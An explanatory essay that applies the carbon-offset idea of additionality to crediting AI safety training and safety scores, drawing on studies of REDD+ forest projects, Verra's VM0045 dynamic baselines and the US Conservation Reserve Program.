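# Crediting only counterfactual improvements when rewarding AI systems for safe behavior

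## What it means to credit only an improvement

A result has additionality if it would not have occurred without the incentive or intervention credited for it. The term is used mainly in the carbon offset market. An offset is a cut in greenhouse gas emissions that a company pays someone else to make so that it can claim to have balanced out its own continuing emissions. The claim holds only if the payment caused the cut. A similar problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the safe behavior that AI models get credit for would have appeared anyway. Developers reward models for safe behavior during training, and both developers and outside graders publish scores for how safely the finished models behave.

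The Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation group, sold carbon offsets on 9,700 acres of its own land. California's regulator certified the offsets because the society could legally have logged the forest. Salzman and Weisbach's *The Additionality Double Standard* lists the sale among the offset market's embarrassments, because the society would almost certainly have conserved the land without the money.

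The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention, with all else the same. In this case, it was very likely a standing forest. The baseline is the estimate of the counterfactual that a program subtracts from the observed result to calculate credit. Here, the baseline was a forest with fewer trees. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual, credit always depends on the baseline. If the baseline is worse than the counterfactual, the program over-credits, meaning that it gives more credit than the real improvement warrants.

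A carbon-credit project is additional only if it would not go ahead without the payment. Offset Guide's *Additionality*, an explainer on credit quality, warns against calling a project additional just because emissions are lower than they would be without the project. For example, California law requires landfill operators to capture their methane. The capture lowers emissions, but a credit for it changes nothing because the operators must do it anyway. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A model that refuses to help with a bomb does better than one that helps, but that comparison doesn't show whether a reward for refusing made the difference.

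### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, by scoring the actions it tries. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the response, and the model itself is the policy. A reward is a number assigned to a response, and training shifts the policy toward responses with higher rewards. The reward can come from a person, a program or a second model. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the traditional method, in which developers collect human feedback and use it to train a "reward model" that scores responses.

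Many training algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward before they change the policy. The baseline is usually an average, such as the reward the model typically earns, and subtracting it makes learning steadier. Offset programs also subtract a baseline, but this average describes what the model does now, during training, rather than what it would have done without training. Developers also often compare the trained model with a reference policy, a frozen model that is frequently the one from before reinforcement learning. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* describes the common practice of penalizing the new policy for straying too far from the reference policy.

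### One model, three amounts of credit

Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests before safety training and 950 afterwards. Over the same period, a comparable model that also started at 900 but didn't get the safety training rises to 930. There are at least three ways to give credit for the result.

| Rule | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | 950 | 950 |
| Before and after | 950 − 900 | 50 |
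| Against the comparison model | 950 − 930 | 20 |

The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is strange. Developers change many things at once, and a model can pick up refusals from general training in following instructions. Some refusal is there even earlier. According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, models learn part of the machinery of refusal in pretraining, the first stage, when they learn to predict text. In two model families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, a single direction in the model's internal activity governs refusal both before and after chat training. Pushing the untuned model's activity along that direction makes it refuse more. (A third model, LLaMA 1 7B, gave messier results.)

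If the comparison model is a good stand-in for the counterfactual, the gross figure over-credits safety training by 930 refusals and the before-and-after figure by 30. These amounts depend heavily on the choice of comparison model. One with different data or a different starting point would give a different number that looked just as precise as the 20.

The improvement of 20 is also hard to measure precisely, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 11 refusals. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly −1 to 41, which narrowly fails to rule out that the safety training did nothing. The gross figure has a standard error of only about 7. Giving both models the same requests and comparing them answer by answer would usually help, but the counterfactual improvement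 is generally noisier than the gross figure, even though it is a fairer measure of credit.

The credit of 20 is a net figure, so it doesn't identify twenty particular refusals. If both models faced the same requests, the trained model might have gained exactly 20 refusals and lost none. It might also have gained 70, by refusing every request the comparison model answered, and lost 50, by answering requests the comparison model refused. The net credit is the same, although in the second case training made the model worse on 50 requests.

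The 950 figure is still correct, and it is useful for deciding whether the model is safe enough to use, since that depends on knowing that the model still answers 50 harmful requests in 1,000, whatever the reason. But someone deciding whether the safety training was worth doing, or whether to rely on it for the next model, needs to know the improvement of 20.

### What receives the credit

During training, credit goes to a single sampled response. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a second model to judge each response. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5 points and an unsafe one earns 0, whether or not the trained model would have refused before training.

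Researchers in reinforcement learning ask counterfactual questions about credit, but mostly different ones. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues) measures how much an action influenced later rewards, so the comparison is with the same agent acting differently. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) separates an agent's skill from its luck. Neither paper considers what the agent would have done without its training. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) comes closer. It uses the original pre-trained model to split the fine-tuned model's computation into a pre-training component and a fine-tuning component, and measures how much fine-tuning contributed to an individual response. But a large contribution doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning changed the answer, since the pre-trained model might have produced the same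 refusal through different computation.

Published scores give credit on a larger scale, to a safety method or a whole developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such a grade describes where a company stands, but readers cannot tell from it alone how much is due to the company's own efforts and how much law, common practice or ordinary pretraining would have produced anyway.

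AI agents that respond to incentives are most like the landowner, because they might change what they do in the expectation of credit, whereas a sampled response already exists by the time its reward arrives. It is unclear how far current agents behave this way. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a real incentive must be observable to the agent when it decides, depend on verified outcomes, and affect the agent's choice. Promises written into a prompt fail the first two conditions. In 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks, such wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated computing resources to the agent according to the task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost. That gain probably would not have happened without the resources, but it is weak evidence that the agent was working to get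 them, since a better-equipped agent would do better either way.

Nobody seems to have applied the word "additionality" to rewards in AI training. The most similar designs, such as those mentioned in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), add counterfactual terms to an agent's reward. The comparison with carbon offsets here therefore combines research on environmental credits with research on machine learning, and it has not itself been tested.

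AI policy contains an additionality rule, though not under that name. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a proposed 25% tax credit for developers' research on AI security and responsible development, open only to developers who spend more on it than they did the year before. The stated aim is to pay for new research rather than existing budgets. But the worked example applies the 25% to the developer's entire spending of $40 million, for a benefit of $10 million. If that developer had spent $39 million the year before, a credit on the increase alone would be $250,000. The previous year's spending is also a before-and-after baseline with the same weakness as the 50 in the table, since a growing company's research budget might have risen without the credit.

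### Licensed harm and wasted money

Credit for a change that would have happened anyway can do damage in two ways. The first is by permitting extra harm, as carbon offsets can. Salzman and Weisbach imagine a cap that limits an industry to 100 tons of carbon dioxide. A company in the industry pays a landowner to cut 5 tons, and the regulator lets the industry emit 105. If the landowner's cut is additional, the net total stays at 100. If the landowner would have made the cut anyway, the atmosphere gets 5 tons more than it would have without the offset.

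A subsidy for something that would have happened anyway wastes money. The US low-income housing tax credit has helped finance about 3 million homes since 1986, and developers do not have to show that any of them would have gone unbuilt without it. Tax scholars call the cost of such payments "buying the base". The wasted money adds no housing, but it does not make anyone homeless.

People tolerate subsidies that pay for what would have happened anyway but are scandalized when offsets do the same, and Salzman and Weisbach think this double standard is mostly a matter of framing. They consider three explanations. The first is that the buyer of an offset is a polluter who has made a promise, so a bad offset looks like a broken promise on top of the pollution. The second is that offsets seem to prevent a harm, while subsidies seem to provide a good. The third is that offsets serve a numerical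 target and most subsidies do not. Salzman and Weisbach answer that each description fits both cases. A builder who gentrifies a neighborhood can point to subsidized units as amends, a housing credit can be described as preventing homelessness, and the credit's total is fixed by formula.

This seems right about much of the moral tone but less right about the net effects. A non-additional offset under a cap leaves the world worse off than no offset, because it permits extra pollution, whereas a non-additional housing credit leaves housing about where it was and the treasury poorer. The paper points out that the lost money could have prevented harm elsewhere, but losing it doesn't give anyone permission to do harm. A short post on Grist, an environmental news site, makes the same distinction, arguing that additionality has to be "iron-clad" when someone is selling permission to pollute.

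The number of possible non-additional projects matters too. Grist's *When does additionality matter?* gives the example of a grocer whose coupons mostly reach customers who would have come in anyway. The grocer accepts this because coupons are cheap and sorting customers is hard. Offsets are different partly because so many possible projects are non-additional; landowners regularly ask whether they can earn credits for leaving a tract undeveloped. Salzman and Weisbach are sympathetic to looser rules, but they conclude that offsets need some test because every forest and farm could claim to be storing carbon, and worthless credits would otherwise flood the market.

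### Rewards and release decisions

A training reward looks much more like a subsidy, because a refusal that earns 1.5 points doesn't give anyone permission to do harm elsewhere. But the developer can still waste a limited budget of computing time, graded responses and opportunities to change the model. At the start of training in the example above, the model would earn the full reward on nine in ten harmful requests for non-additional behavior, refusals it already gives. Whether this wastes the budget depends on what the algorithm does with those rewards and on whether the old refusals would survive without them.

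A safety score that justifies a release is closer to an offset, but only in some uses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has sufficiently minimized the risks. Evidence of safety therefore works as a license. The stakes have grown since then: in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's higher "Critical" threshold, for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. (The framework itself is changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.)

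Taken literally, a rule like this concerns the risk that remains, so additionality has no bearing on it. If a model gives 50 harmful answers per 1,000, the remaining risk is the same whatever made the other 950 harmless. The improvement starts to resemble an offset when a developer uses it to justify taking more risk. Suppose the developer releases a more capable model, reasoning that safety training removes 50 harmful answers per 1,000 and so makes room for the extra danger. If the training removes only 20, and the other 30 were removed by something the new model lacks, then the developer has accepted a risk that nothing offsets, as in the example of the 105-ton cap.

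Some companies' rules contain a more direct version, in which the developer subtracts a baseline from the *harm*. The remainder is usually called marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to that baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards once a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's version required that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

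Suppose a rival's model answers 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and a developer's own model answers 50. The developer could let its figure rise to 90, still have the safer model, and argue that it has added little risk because the rival's model is already available. That argument may be sound when the risk is a determined attacker with access to both models. It fails for accidents such as bad medical advice, because these probably increase with the number of people using a model, as Williams and colleagues point out.

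Whether something counts as an improvement depends largely on the baseline, which companies often leave vague. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI systems with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. With the second baseline, each release can look harmless compared with the one before it. Once a developer has relaxed its safeguards for one model, that model becomes part of the baseline for its next.

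## How carbon programs set baselines and how much they over-credited

Carbon programs write down how to calculate a baseline, and satellites record what happens to similar forests that nobody paid to protect, so researchers can check how far off the baselines were. Most of these checks concern REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation), in which projects in tropical countries sell credits for keeping forest standing. Each credit represents one ton of carbon dioxide.

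### Building a static baseline

A static baseline is a forecast that stays fixed for years. Developers of the first REDD+ projects built theirs in roughly four steps:

1. Pick a reference area, usually nearby, that seems to face the same pressures as the project.
2. Measure how quickly the reference area lost forest in the past.
3. Project that loss forward with an average, a fitted curve or a simulation.
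4. At each review, subtract the clearing observed inside the project from the forecast, and convert the hectares saved into tons of carbon dioxide.

The forecast usually stood for ten years, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023). Developers also had considerable freedom in making it, because they could choose among several methodologies approved by Verra, the nonprofit that runs the certification standard. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. Two required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to fall within 10% of the project's range, another allowed 20%, and the last set no requirement.

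A modest error in the forecast can cause a large error in the credit. Suppose a 10,000-hectare project loses 40 hectares of forest a year. The reference area lost 1% a year, so the developer forecasts a loss of 100 hectares and claims to have saved 60. If similar unprotected forest of the same size is losing only 50 hectares a year, the project has saved 10. A forecast twice as high as it should have been has therefore produced six times as much credit as the project earned.

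### Checking the forecasts against real forests

West and colleagues replaced the forecasts with observations for 27 projects in six countries. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of unprotected areas in the same country whose combined deforestation had tracked the project's before it began. They used clearing in those areas after the start date to estimate the counterfactual. Of the 26 sites that matched well enough to keep, six showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, and the controls supported about 5.5 million, or 6%.

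In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the published version of that study to be retracted or heavily revised. Some of them work for the firm Space Intelligence, and one sat on a Verra advisory group. Several of their objections are hard to dismiss. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest, but three of its four control areas were mostly savanna. The project also lay entirely inside a logging concession that it aimed to keep inactive, while the controls had no logging concessions. When Mitchard and colleagues removed a single filter from the matching procedure, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

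They also worked out how errors in satellite data distort the comparison. Suppose the satellite map catches a share *R*<sub>d</sub> of real clearing and wrongly flags a share *R*<sub>f</sub> of standing forest. If both rates are the same in the project and the control, then

measured difference = (*R*<sub>d</sub> − *R*<sub>f</sub>) × true difference.

For dry African forests, one study put the rates at 0.19 and 0.08, so a project that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped only 11% of it. In wet tropical forests the rates are about 0.83 and 0.002, so the same project would appear to have stopped about 83%. Any imperfect detector shrinks the measured difference in this way, including a grader that misses some of a model's harmful answers.

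These objections weaken the verdicts on single projects much more than they weaken the overall finding. Mitchard and colleagues calculate that correcting two arithmetic errors would raise the share of credits backed by real reductions from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still leaves about ten credits for every ton of real reductions. The bigger worry is that one study's matching choices drove the result, which is easier to settle by comparing several studies.

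### Six evaluations of 44 projects

In April 2026, Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations, two of them by West's group, that used different matching methods and three satellite datasets. Some of the evaluators, including West, are co-authors of the synthesis. The 44 projects make up 45% of those that were producing credits by 2020.

Most of the projects seem to have done some good. Thirty-six of the 44 lost less forest than their controls, although the difference was statistically significant for only 12. But together, the 44 projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio per project was only 4.1, because the projects that issued the most credits exaggerated the most. Without the nine biggest issuers, the total claim was about 4 times too high. Three projects, two in Madagascar and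 one in Peru, claimed less than they had achieved.

The synthesis also tested the complaint about satellite maps. Inside the project areas, a European Union map showed a median deforestation rate of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' maps, so the public map was not missing clearing that the developers had caught. This doesn't fully answer Mitchard and colleagues, who criticized a different map. But three of the six evaluations used the European map, and the over-crediting appears in those too.

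To find the causes, Swinfield and colleagues took the 17 projects with enough data and swapped the developers' inputs into the independent estimate one after another.

| Estimate | Median avoided deforestation per year |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | 0.18% |
| With the developer's figure for clearing inside the project | 0.20% |
| With the developer's reference area as the comparison | 0.64% |
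| With clearing in the reference area scaled to the developer's maps | 0.35% |
| As certified, with the developer's forecast | 0.95% |

The choice of reference area accounts for about 57% of the gap and the forecasting for about 78%. These add up to more than 100% because the change of maps moved the estimate in the opposite direction. The split is uncertain, since most of the steps were not statistically significant and the 0.35% depends on an assumed ratio between the two kinds of map.

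The reference areas were poor matches for the projects. One Peruvian project used adjacent land that was an average of 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, while the project was 25.5 hours away. The adjacent land was also 78% forested, compared with 95% for the project. Across the 17 projects, the reference areas lost 0.69% of their forest a year, while the matched controls lost 0.41%.

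### Other kinds of project

Over-crediting extends beyond forest projects. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had issued almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits to date. They estimate that less than 16% of those credits represent real reductions. The figure is 68% for destroying HFC-23 (an industrial waste gas), 25% for avoided deforestation, 16% for destroying the gas SF₆ and 11% for efficient cookstoves. For wind farms in China and improved forest management in the United States, the underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction. Probst and colleagues count both as zero, which may make their overall estimate somewhat too low, because an effect too small to detect need not be zero.

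The best results come from projects where it is clearest what would have happened without credits. A factory has no business reason to destroy HFC-23 unless somebody pays or forces it to. A wind farm earns most of its money by selling electricity, so credit revenue rarely determines whether anyone builds it.

Some over-crediting has little to do with baselines. In a randomized trial of one Indian cookstove project, 40% of the households that received a new stove also kept using the old one, and firewood use did not fall significantly. Developers of forest projects also tend to overstate how much carbon a hectare holds. A check of 12 projects found estimates 23% to 30% above those in the scientific literature, and the deforestation figures above don't include that error.

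Two research teams evaluated the same 26 forest projects. One estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other estimated 18.5%, and their project-by-project estimates had a correlation of only 0.4. Both found that far too many credits had been issued, but they agreed much less about which projects had earned them.

### California's regional averages

California's own offset program sets its forest baseline differently. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* (Coffield, Vo and colleagues, 2022) explains that the baseline is a fixed 100-year scenario, which for most projects depends on the average carbon stock of forests in the region. A project earns credit for the carbon it holds above the baseline. It receives much of that credit at the start, for trees that are already standing, because the program assumes the owner would otherwise have logged down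 to the average.

The result depends on which forests go into the average. Badgley and colleagues found that the regional average poorly represented the mix of species on many projects' land, which led to over-crediting of nearly 30%. That figure covers only this error and doesn't account for whether the owners would have logged at all.

Coffield and colleagues examined 37 projects in California for signs that owners had changed their behavior. Carbon was not building up faster after enrollment than before, and harvesting had not declined on most of the land. Most forests in the northwest of the state had been gaining carbon since at least the mid-1980s, whether or not they were in the program, so a flat baseline fell further below the real trend every year. Stapp and colleagues studied 90 projects across the country and also found no significant effect in the first five years, according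 to a summary by Probst and colleagues. Differences in which landowners sign up partly explain these results.

Satellite estimates of carbon have biases, but ground measurements also indicate over-crediting. Song, Aldy and colleagues (2025), in *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects*, matched 62 projects in 20 northern states to plots that the US Forest Service measures. They conclude that the projects selling into California's market were non-additional and that those selling to voluntary buyers issued about 1.8 times as many credits as were justified. In their simulations, the owners' choice of market made sense only if the baselines assumed about twice as much logging as was actually observed. Their model predicts that realistic baselines would end the over-crediting, but that fewer owners would take part and total emission reductions would fall. An accurate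 baseline can therefore prevent some real improvements by driving away people who would have made them.

### Measuring the baseline as events unfold

A dynamic baseline replaces the forecast with repeated measurements of comparable forest. The clearest example is VM0045, the methodology in Verra's *Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories* (2025). It covers changes such as logging less, logging later or clearing competing shrubs. In the United States, a developer follows these steps for each sample plot in the project:

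1. Start from the plots in the Forest Service's national inventory. Keep those outside the project with the same forest type, origin (planted or natural), ownership class and ecological region. If fewer than 50 remain, widen the region.
2. Score how much each candidate differed from the project plot before the project began, on features such as stand age, site productivity, slope and distance to a road. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the features' different scales and for correlations between them.
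3. Take the ten closest candidates and weight each by the inverse of its distance. If the distances are *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>10</sub>, plot *j* gets the weight (1/*d*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ(1/*d*<sub>k</sub>), so the weights sum to 1.
4. Check the match across the whole project. For every feature, the averages of the project plots and the weighted controls must lie within 0.25 standard deviations of each other. If they don't, repeat the matching with fewer than ten plots.
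5. Fix the chosen plots and their weights for the whole crediting period.
6. As new measurements arrive, subtract the weighted change in carbon on the control plots from the change on the project plots. Adjust the difference for logging displaced elsewhere and reduce it for uncertainty. If the result is positive, the project counts as additional and earns that amount.

The list of control plots is fixed, but the baseline changes with the carbon measured on them. If timber prices collapse and owners everywhere log less, carbon rises on the control plots too, so the project earns no credits for the increase caused by the slump. Under a static baseline, it would have earned them. The baseline adjusts slowly, however, because the Forest Service remeasures plots every five to seven years in the East and every ten in the West.

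Developers keep a little discretion. They can add features to the matching if they justify them, and they can set their own limits on how much a control plot differs from a project plot.

VM0045 has existed since 2022 but has a very short record. In December 2025, Verra issued 18,326 credits to a program for small family-owned forests in Central Appalachia (Verra, 2025). These were the first credits under the methodology to carry a quality label from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an industry standards body that has approved the current version. In May 2026, Verra opened a consultation on extending the methodology to countries with suitable forest inventories (Verra, 2026). *Avoiding over-crediting of forestry carbon offsets under the new global carbon market* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends dynamic matched baselines for the market under the Paris Agreement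 as well.

There is little evidence yet on whether VM0045 gives the right amount of credit. In *Dynamic baselines close an offsets loophole*, Zarakas and Badgley (2025) welcome the reduced freedom for developers but point out that the public can't check the matches, because the program doesn't disclose where its forests are. The rating company BeZero got the locations, and a quick screening found a property with steep ridgetops that nobody was likely to log, and at least one that already had a conservation easement requiring sustainable forestry.

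### Correcting a model after the fact

The Nature Conservancy's *Improved Forest Management Decoder* notes that a baseline can also be dynamic without being measured on other land. For example, the *Tool for Dynamic Evaluation of Baselines* (2025) from ACR, a carbon registry, keeps a 100-year model of the logging that would have happened without the project. At each verification, the developer checks whether the modeled logging for the period just ended would have been legal and physically possible, and whether nearby mills could have taken the timber. Other tests cover forestry practice and financial feasibility. If a new law would have banned part of the logging, the developer removes that part from the baseline, and the project earns less credit. At least every five years, the developer also reassesses the whole model and rebuilds it if a test fails.

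These checks remove logging that could not have happened from the baseline, but they are weaker against logging that the owner could have done but wouldn't have. The Massachusetts Audubon Society's forest is an example, since cutting there was legal and presumably feasible. Some ACR projects must also keep their baseline harvests below those observed on a comparable property, which helps but again raises the question of which property to choose. VM0045 handles the problem better in principle, because its control plots include owners who could have logged and didn't.

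### What matching cannot fix

Matching can only balance recorded characteristics, and no inventory records a landowner's plans. VM0045 includes slope among its features, so it should partly address the ridgetop problem, but a conservationist and a timber company can own equally steep, equally old stands. The REDD+ evaluations share this weakness. Swinfield and colleagues had to use travel time to healthcare in 2019 as a proxy for the economic value of land, although most of the projects had begun before then. They cite an analysis suggesting that an unrecorded factor would need several times the influence of the strongest recorded one to overturn the finding of over-crediting. This gives much more confidence in the general conclusion than in the result for any single project.

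Spillovers can also make a project look better than it is, because loggers it drives into a control area increase clearing there. Some evaluations use only control areas beyond a certain distance from the project, but this may not be enough.

Even if a small project has no effect, noise will put its measured result above zero about half the time, and VM0045 treats a positive result as additional after deductions. Buying credits from many projects averages out such errors but doesn't remove a bias that all the projects share. West and colleagues add that a long-running project may eventually have no suitable controls left.

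Random assignment would remove the hidden differences. In May, Verra (2026) published a draft methodology that uses randomized trials for treatments such as adding fungi to the soil when planting trees. Each project would leave part of its own land untreated as the control. This should give a much cleaner estimate of what the fungi do, but it doesn't show whether the owner would have used them without the credits, since the same owner controls both the treated and untreated land. Additionality depends on both the effect of a practice and the effect of paying for it.

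### Approving whole categories

*An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets* (Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators stop judging projects one by one. Such judgments are hard partly because developers have a reason to tell investors that a project is profitable and regulators that it isn't. Instead, each country would have a list of eligible project types, and every project of a listed type would be approved automatically but receive only a fraction of its credits. If about half of a country's wind farms are additional, each would receive about half its credits. The total would then be roughly right, though the amount would be wrong for nearly every project. Regulators would update the lists and fractions as laws and markets change.

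In a simulation based on Chinese wind farms, giving partial credit cut emissions by about 10,000 tons more per project per year than a lenient case-by-case regime, and more than tripled the reduction per dollar. The simulation assumes that half of the projects are additional, based on research on India. However, partial credit is too little to make some additional projects worth building. The method loses its advantage when the projects in a category differ too much from one another, and an accurate, unbiased regulator can sometimes do better.

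### Who chose the comparison, and when

Swinfield and colleagues found that most of the REDD+ projects could have produced a more credible estimate by using another approved methodology or different settings in the same one. For four projects, one of the approved methodologies produced estimates that did not differ significantly from the independent ones. But developers chose the methodology and settings, and both they and the certifiers stood to gain from more credits. Some of the inflation may have been deliberate, but a developer who honestly preferred a forecast of more deforestation would also have over-credited.

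Baselines could over-credit projects even when nobody had tried to game them. Projects in the Brazilian Amazon based theirs on the years before 2004, when deforestation was high. The government then cracked down and deforestation fell across the region, so the fixed baselines probably credited the projects with part of the reduction the government had caused.

Under Verra's newer rules for REDD+, developers no longer pick the reference area. Independent data providers calculate the baseline from the average deforestation rate of a whole jurisdiction. The baseline is still a forecast, though, and in jurisdictions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Swinfield and colleagues propose issuing credits only after measuring both the project and its controls.

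The same problems can arise when crediting AI systems for safe behavior. An AI developer that selects its own comparison model after seeing the results has the same freedom as a landowner choosing a reference area. A count of refusals taken once, before training, is a static baseline that can go out of date, as the Amazon forecasts did.

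## Why credit tends to go to those who need to change least

Landowners know their own plans, and those who never meant to clear their land give up the least by promising not to. As a result, the people who apply for credit are disproportionately those who would change least by participating, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

### A price that buys no change

*Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) models a program that pays landowners to stop farming a piece of land. Each landowner privately knows two things. The first is the cost *c*, the smallest payment for which the owner would sign a contract, which covers any crops the owner would give up and the nuisance of paperwork, audits and special seed. The second is *a*<sub>0</sub>, which is 1 if the owner would conserve the land without a contract and 0 if the owner would farm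 it.

Everyone who signs conserves, so if conserved land is worth *B* to society, a contract is worth *B*(1 − *a*<sub>0</sub>), or

net benefit = *B*(1 − *a*<sub>0</sub>) − *c*

after the owner's cost. An owner who would have conserved anyway adds nothing and still bears the cost. But owners sign whenever the price is at least *c*, whatever their *a*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose a program pays landowners to conserve their plots. Sixty owners would conserve anyway and would sign for 20 each, while another 40 would otherwise farm and want 60 each. If the program offers 40, only the first group signs, and it spends 2,400 without changing how any land is used. If it offers 60, everyone signs, and everyone gets 60 because the program can't tell the two groups apart. It then spends 6,000 to conserve 40 plots that would have been farmed, or 150 per plot.

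The payments only move money around, so the real costs are the owners' own, which total 60 × 20 + 40 × 60 = 3,600. The benefits total 40*B*, so the program does more good than harm only if *B* is above 90. If *B* is 80, each of the 40 useful contracts would be worth having on its own, but any price high enough to attract those owners also attracts the 60 whose contracts are useless, so it is better not to run the program.

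Private buyers are in a worse position, because each of them expects to get an average contract. At a price of 60, only four in ten contracts are additional, so the average one is worth 0.4*B*, and nobody pays 60 unless *B* is at least 150. If *B* is between 90 and 150, a public program would be worthwhile but a private market would collapse.

This depends on low cost going together with low additionality. Poor soil links the two, because its owner has little to lose by signing and little reason to farm. Paperwork weakens the link, because an owner who would conserve anyway may still be put off by the forms. Aspelund and Russo therefore estimate how expected additionality changes with cost instead of assuming it rises.

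### Three in four marginal winners

The data come from the US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers $1.6 to $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production, usually for ten years. In their bids, landowners name a yearly rent and choose extra measures such as planting trees. The Department of Agriculture scores each bid on the rent, the measures and the environmental sensitivity of the land, and accepts every bid above a cutoff. It scores all bids as if the landowner would otherwise farm the land.

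Nobody knows the cutoff in advance, so landowners just above it should resemble those just below. Aspelund and Russo compared the two groups, a method called regression discontinuity. Both groups farmed the same share of their land before the auctions, but afterwards the winners farmed about eight percentage points less. Bidders offer about a third of their land on average, so the gap would have been several times larger if every contract had changed what the owner did. Depending on the data and specification, between 21% and 31% of marginal winners were additional, meaning they would not have conserved without the money.

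Cheating doesn't explain the shortfall. Aerial photographs of more than 1,000 contracted fields showed no sign that owners were breaking the rules, and winners did not farm their other fields more intensively to make up for the lost land.

The losing bids show whether this is adverse selection or just a large number of non-additional owners, because satellite images reveal what losing bidders do with their land without a contract. In the 2016 auction, 82% of bidders lost. Losers who had asked for more money were more likely to go on farming, even after Aspelund and Russo accounted for past land use and soil productivity. They estimate that additionality is eight points higher when an owner's cost is one standard deviation higher. Owners who had offered to plant or maintain trees were especially likely to conserve anyway.

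Since the payment changes the lowest bidders' behavior least, three in four is probably an underestimate for winners as a whole. The program tries to exclude owners who would have stopped farming their land anyway by accepting new land only if the owner farmed it in at least four years of a set period before the auction. But past farming is weak evidence of whether the owner was about to stop.

### Scoring bids by what they change

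Even so, Aspelund and Russo estimate that the program has a net benefit of $126 million per auction, about 15% of what a planner could achieve by choosing contracts based on both cost and expected additionality. They then simulated auctions with different rules.

| Auction | Estimated net benefit |
|---|---|
| Existing auction | $126 million |
| Bidders report true costs, scoring still ignores additionality | Slightly lower |
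| New scores for each type of contract | $254 million |
| New scores for landowner characteristics as well | $300 million |
| Fewer contracts as well | $410 million |

The second row uses a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which sets payments so that bidders do best by reporting their true costs. This auction would choose the best possible set of winners if every landowner would conserve only if paid. In practice it did slightly worse than the existing auction, probably because it is better at selecting low-cost bidders, who often would have conserved anyway. In the example above, an auction for 60 contracts based only on cost would pick the 60 owners who would have conserved anyway, while a lottery among all 100 would pick about 24 who would conserve only if paid.

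The later rows show the same kind of auction, but with bids scored by how much they are likely to change. A tree contract earns fewer points because the landowners who choose it tend to be more likely to have left the land unfarmed anyway. Productive soil earns more because its owner would probably have farmed it. The scores only have to be right on average, and a landowner whose contract is expected to change little can still win by asking for a very low payment.

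These dollar figures are much less certain than the estimate for marginal winners. They depend on published values for clean water, wildlife and other benefits, and on the assumption that people who don't bid now still wouldn't bid under new rules.

### Wind farms that did not need the money

The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations program, let companies in rich countries meet part of their emission targets by buying offset credits from projects in poorer countries. Its board approved a renewable energy project if the expected return was too low to justify building it without credits but high enough with them. Developers supplied the figures, which the board could rarely verify.

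Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, judged whether projects needed credits without estimating anyone's profits. If a developer built wind farm *m* without credits, *m* must have been profitable enough to build. If wind farm *n* received credits but looked at least as profitable as *m* even without them, then *n* would have gone ahead without credits too.

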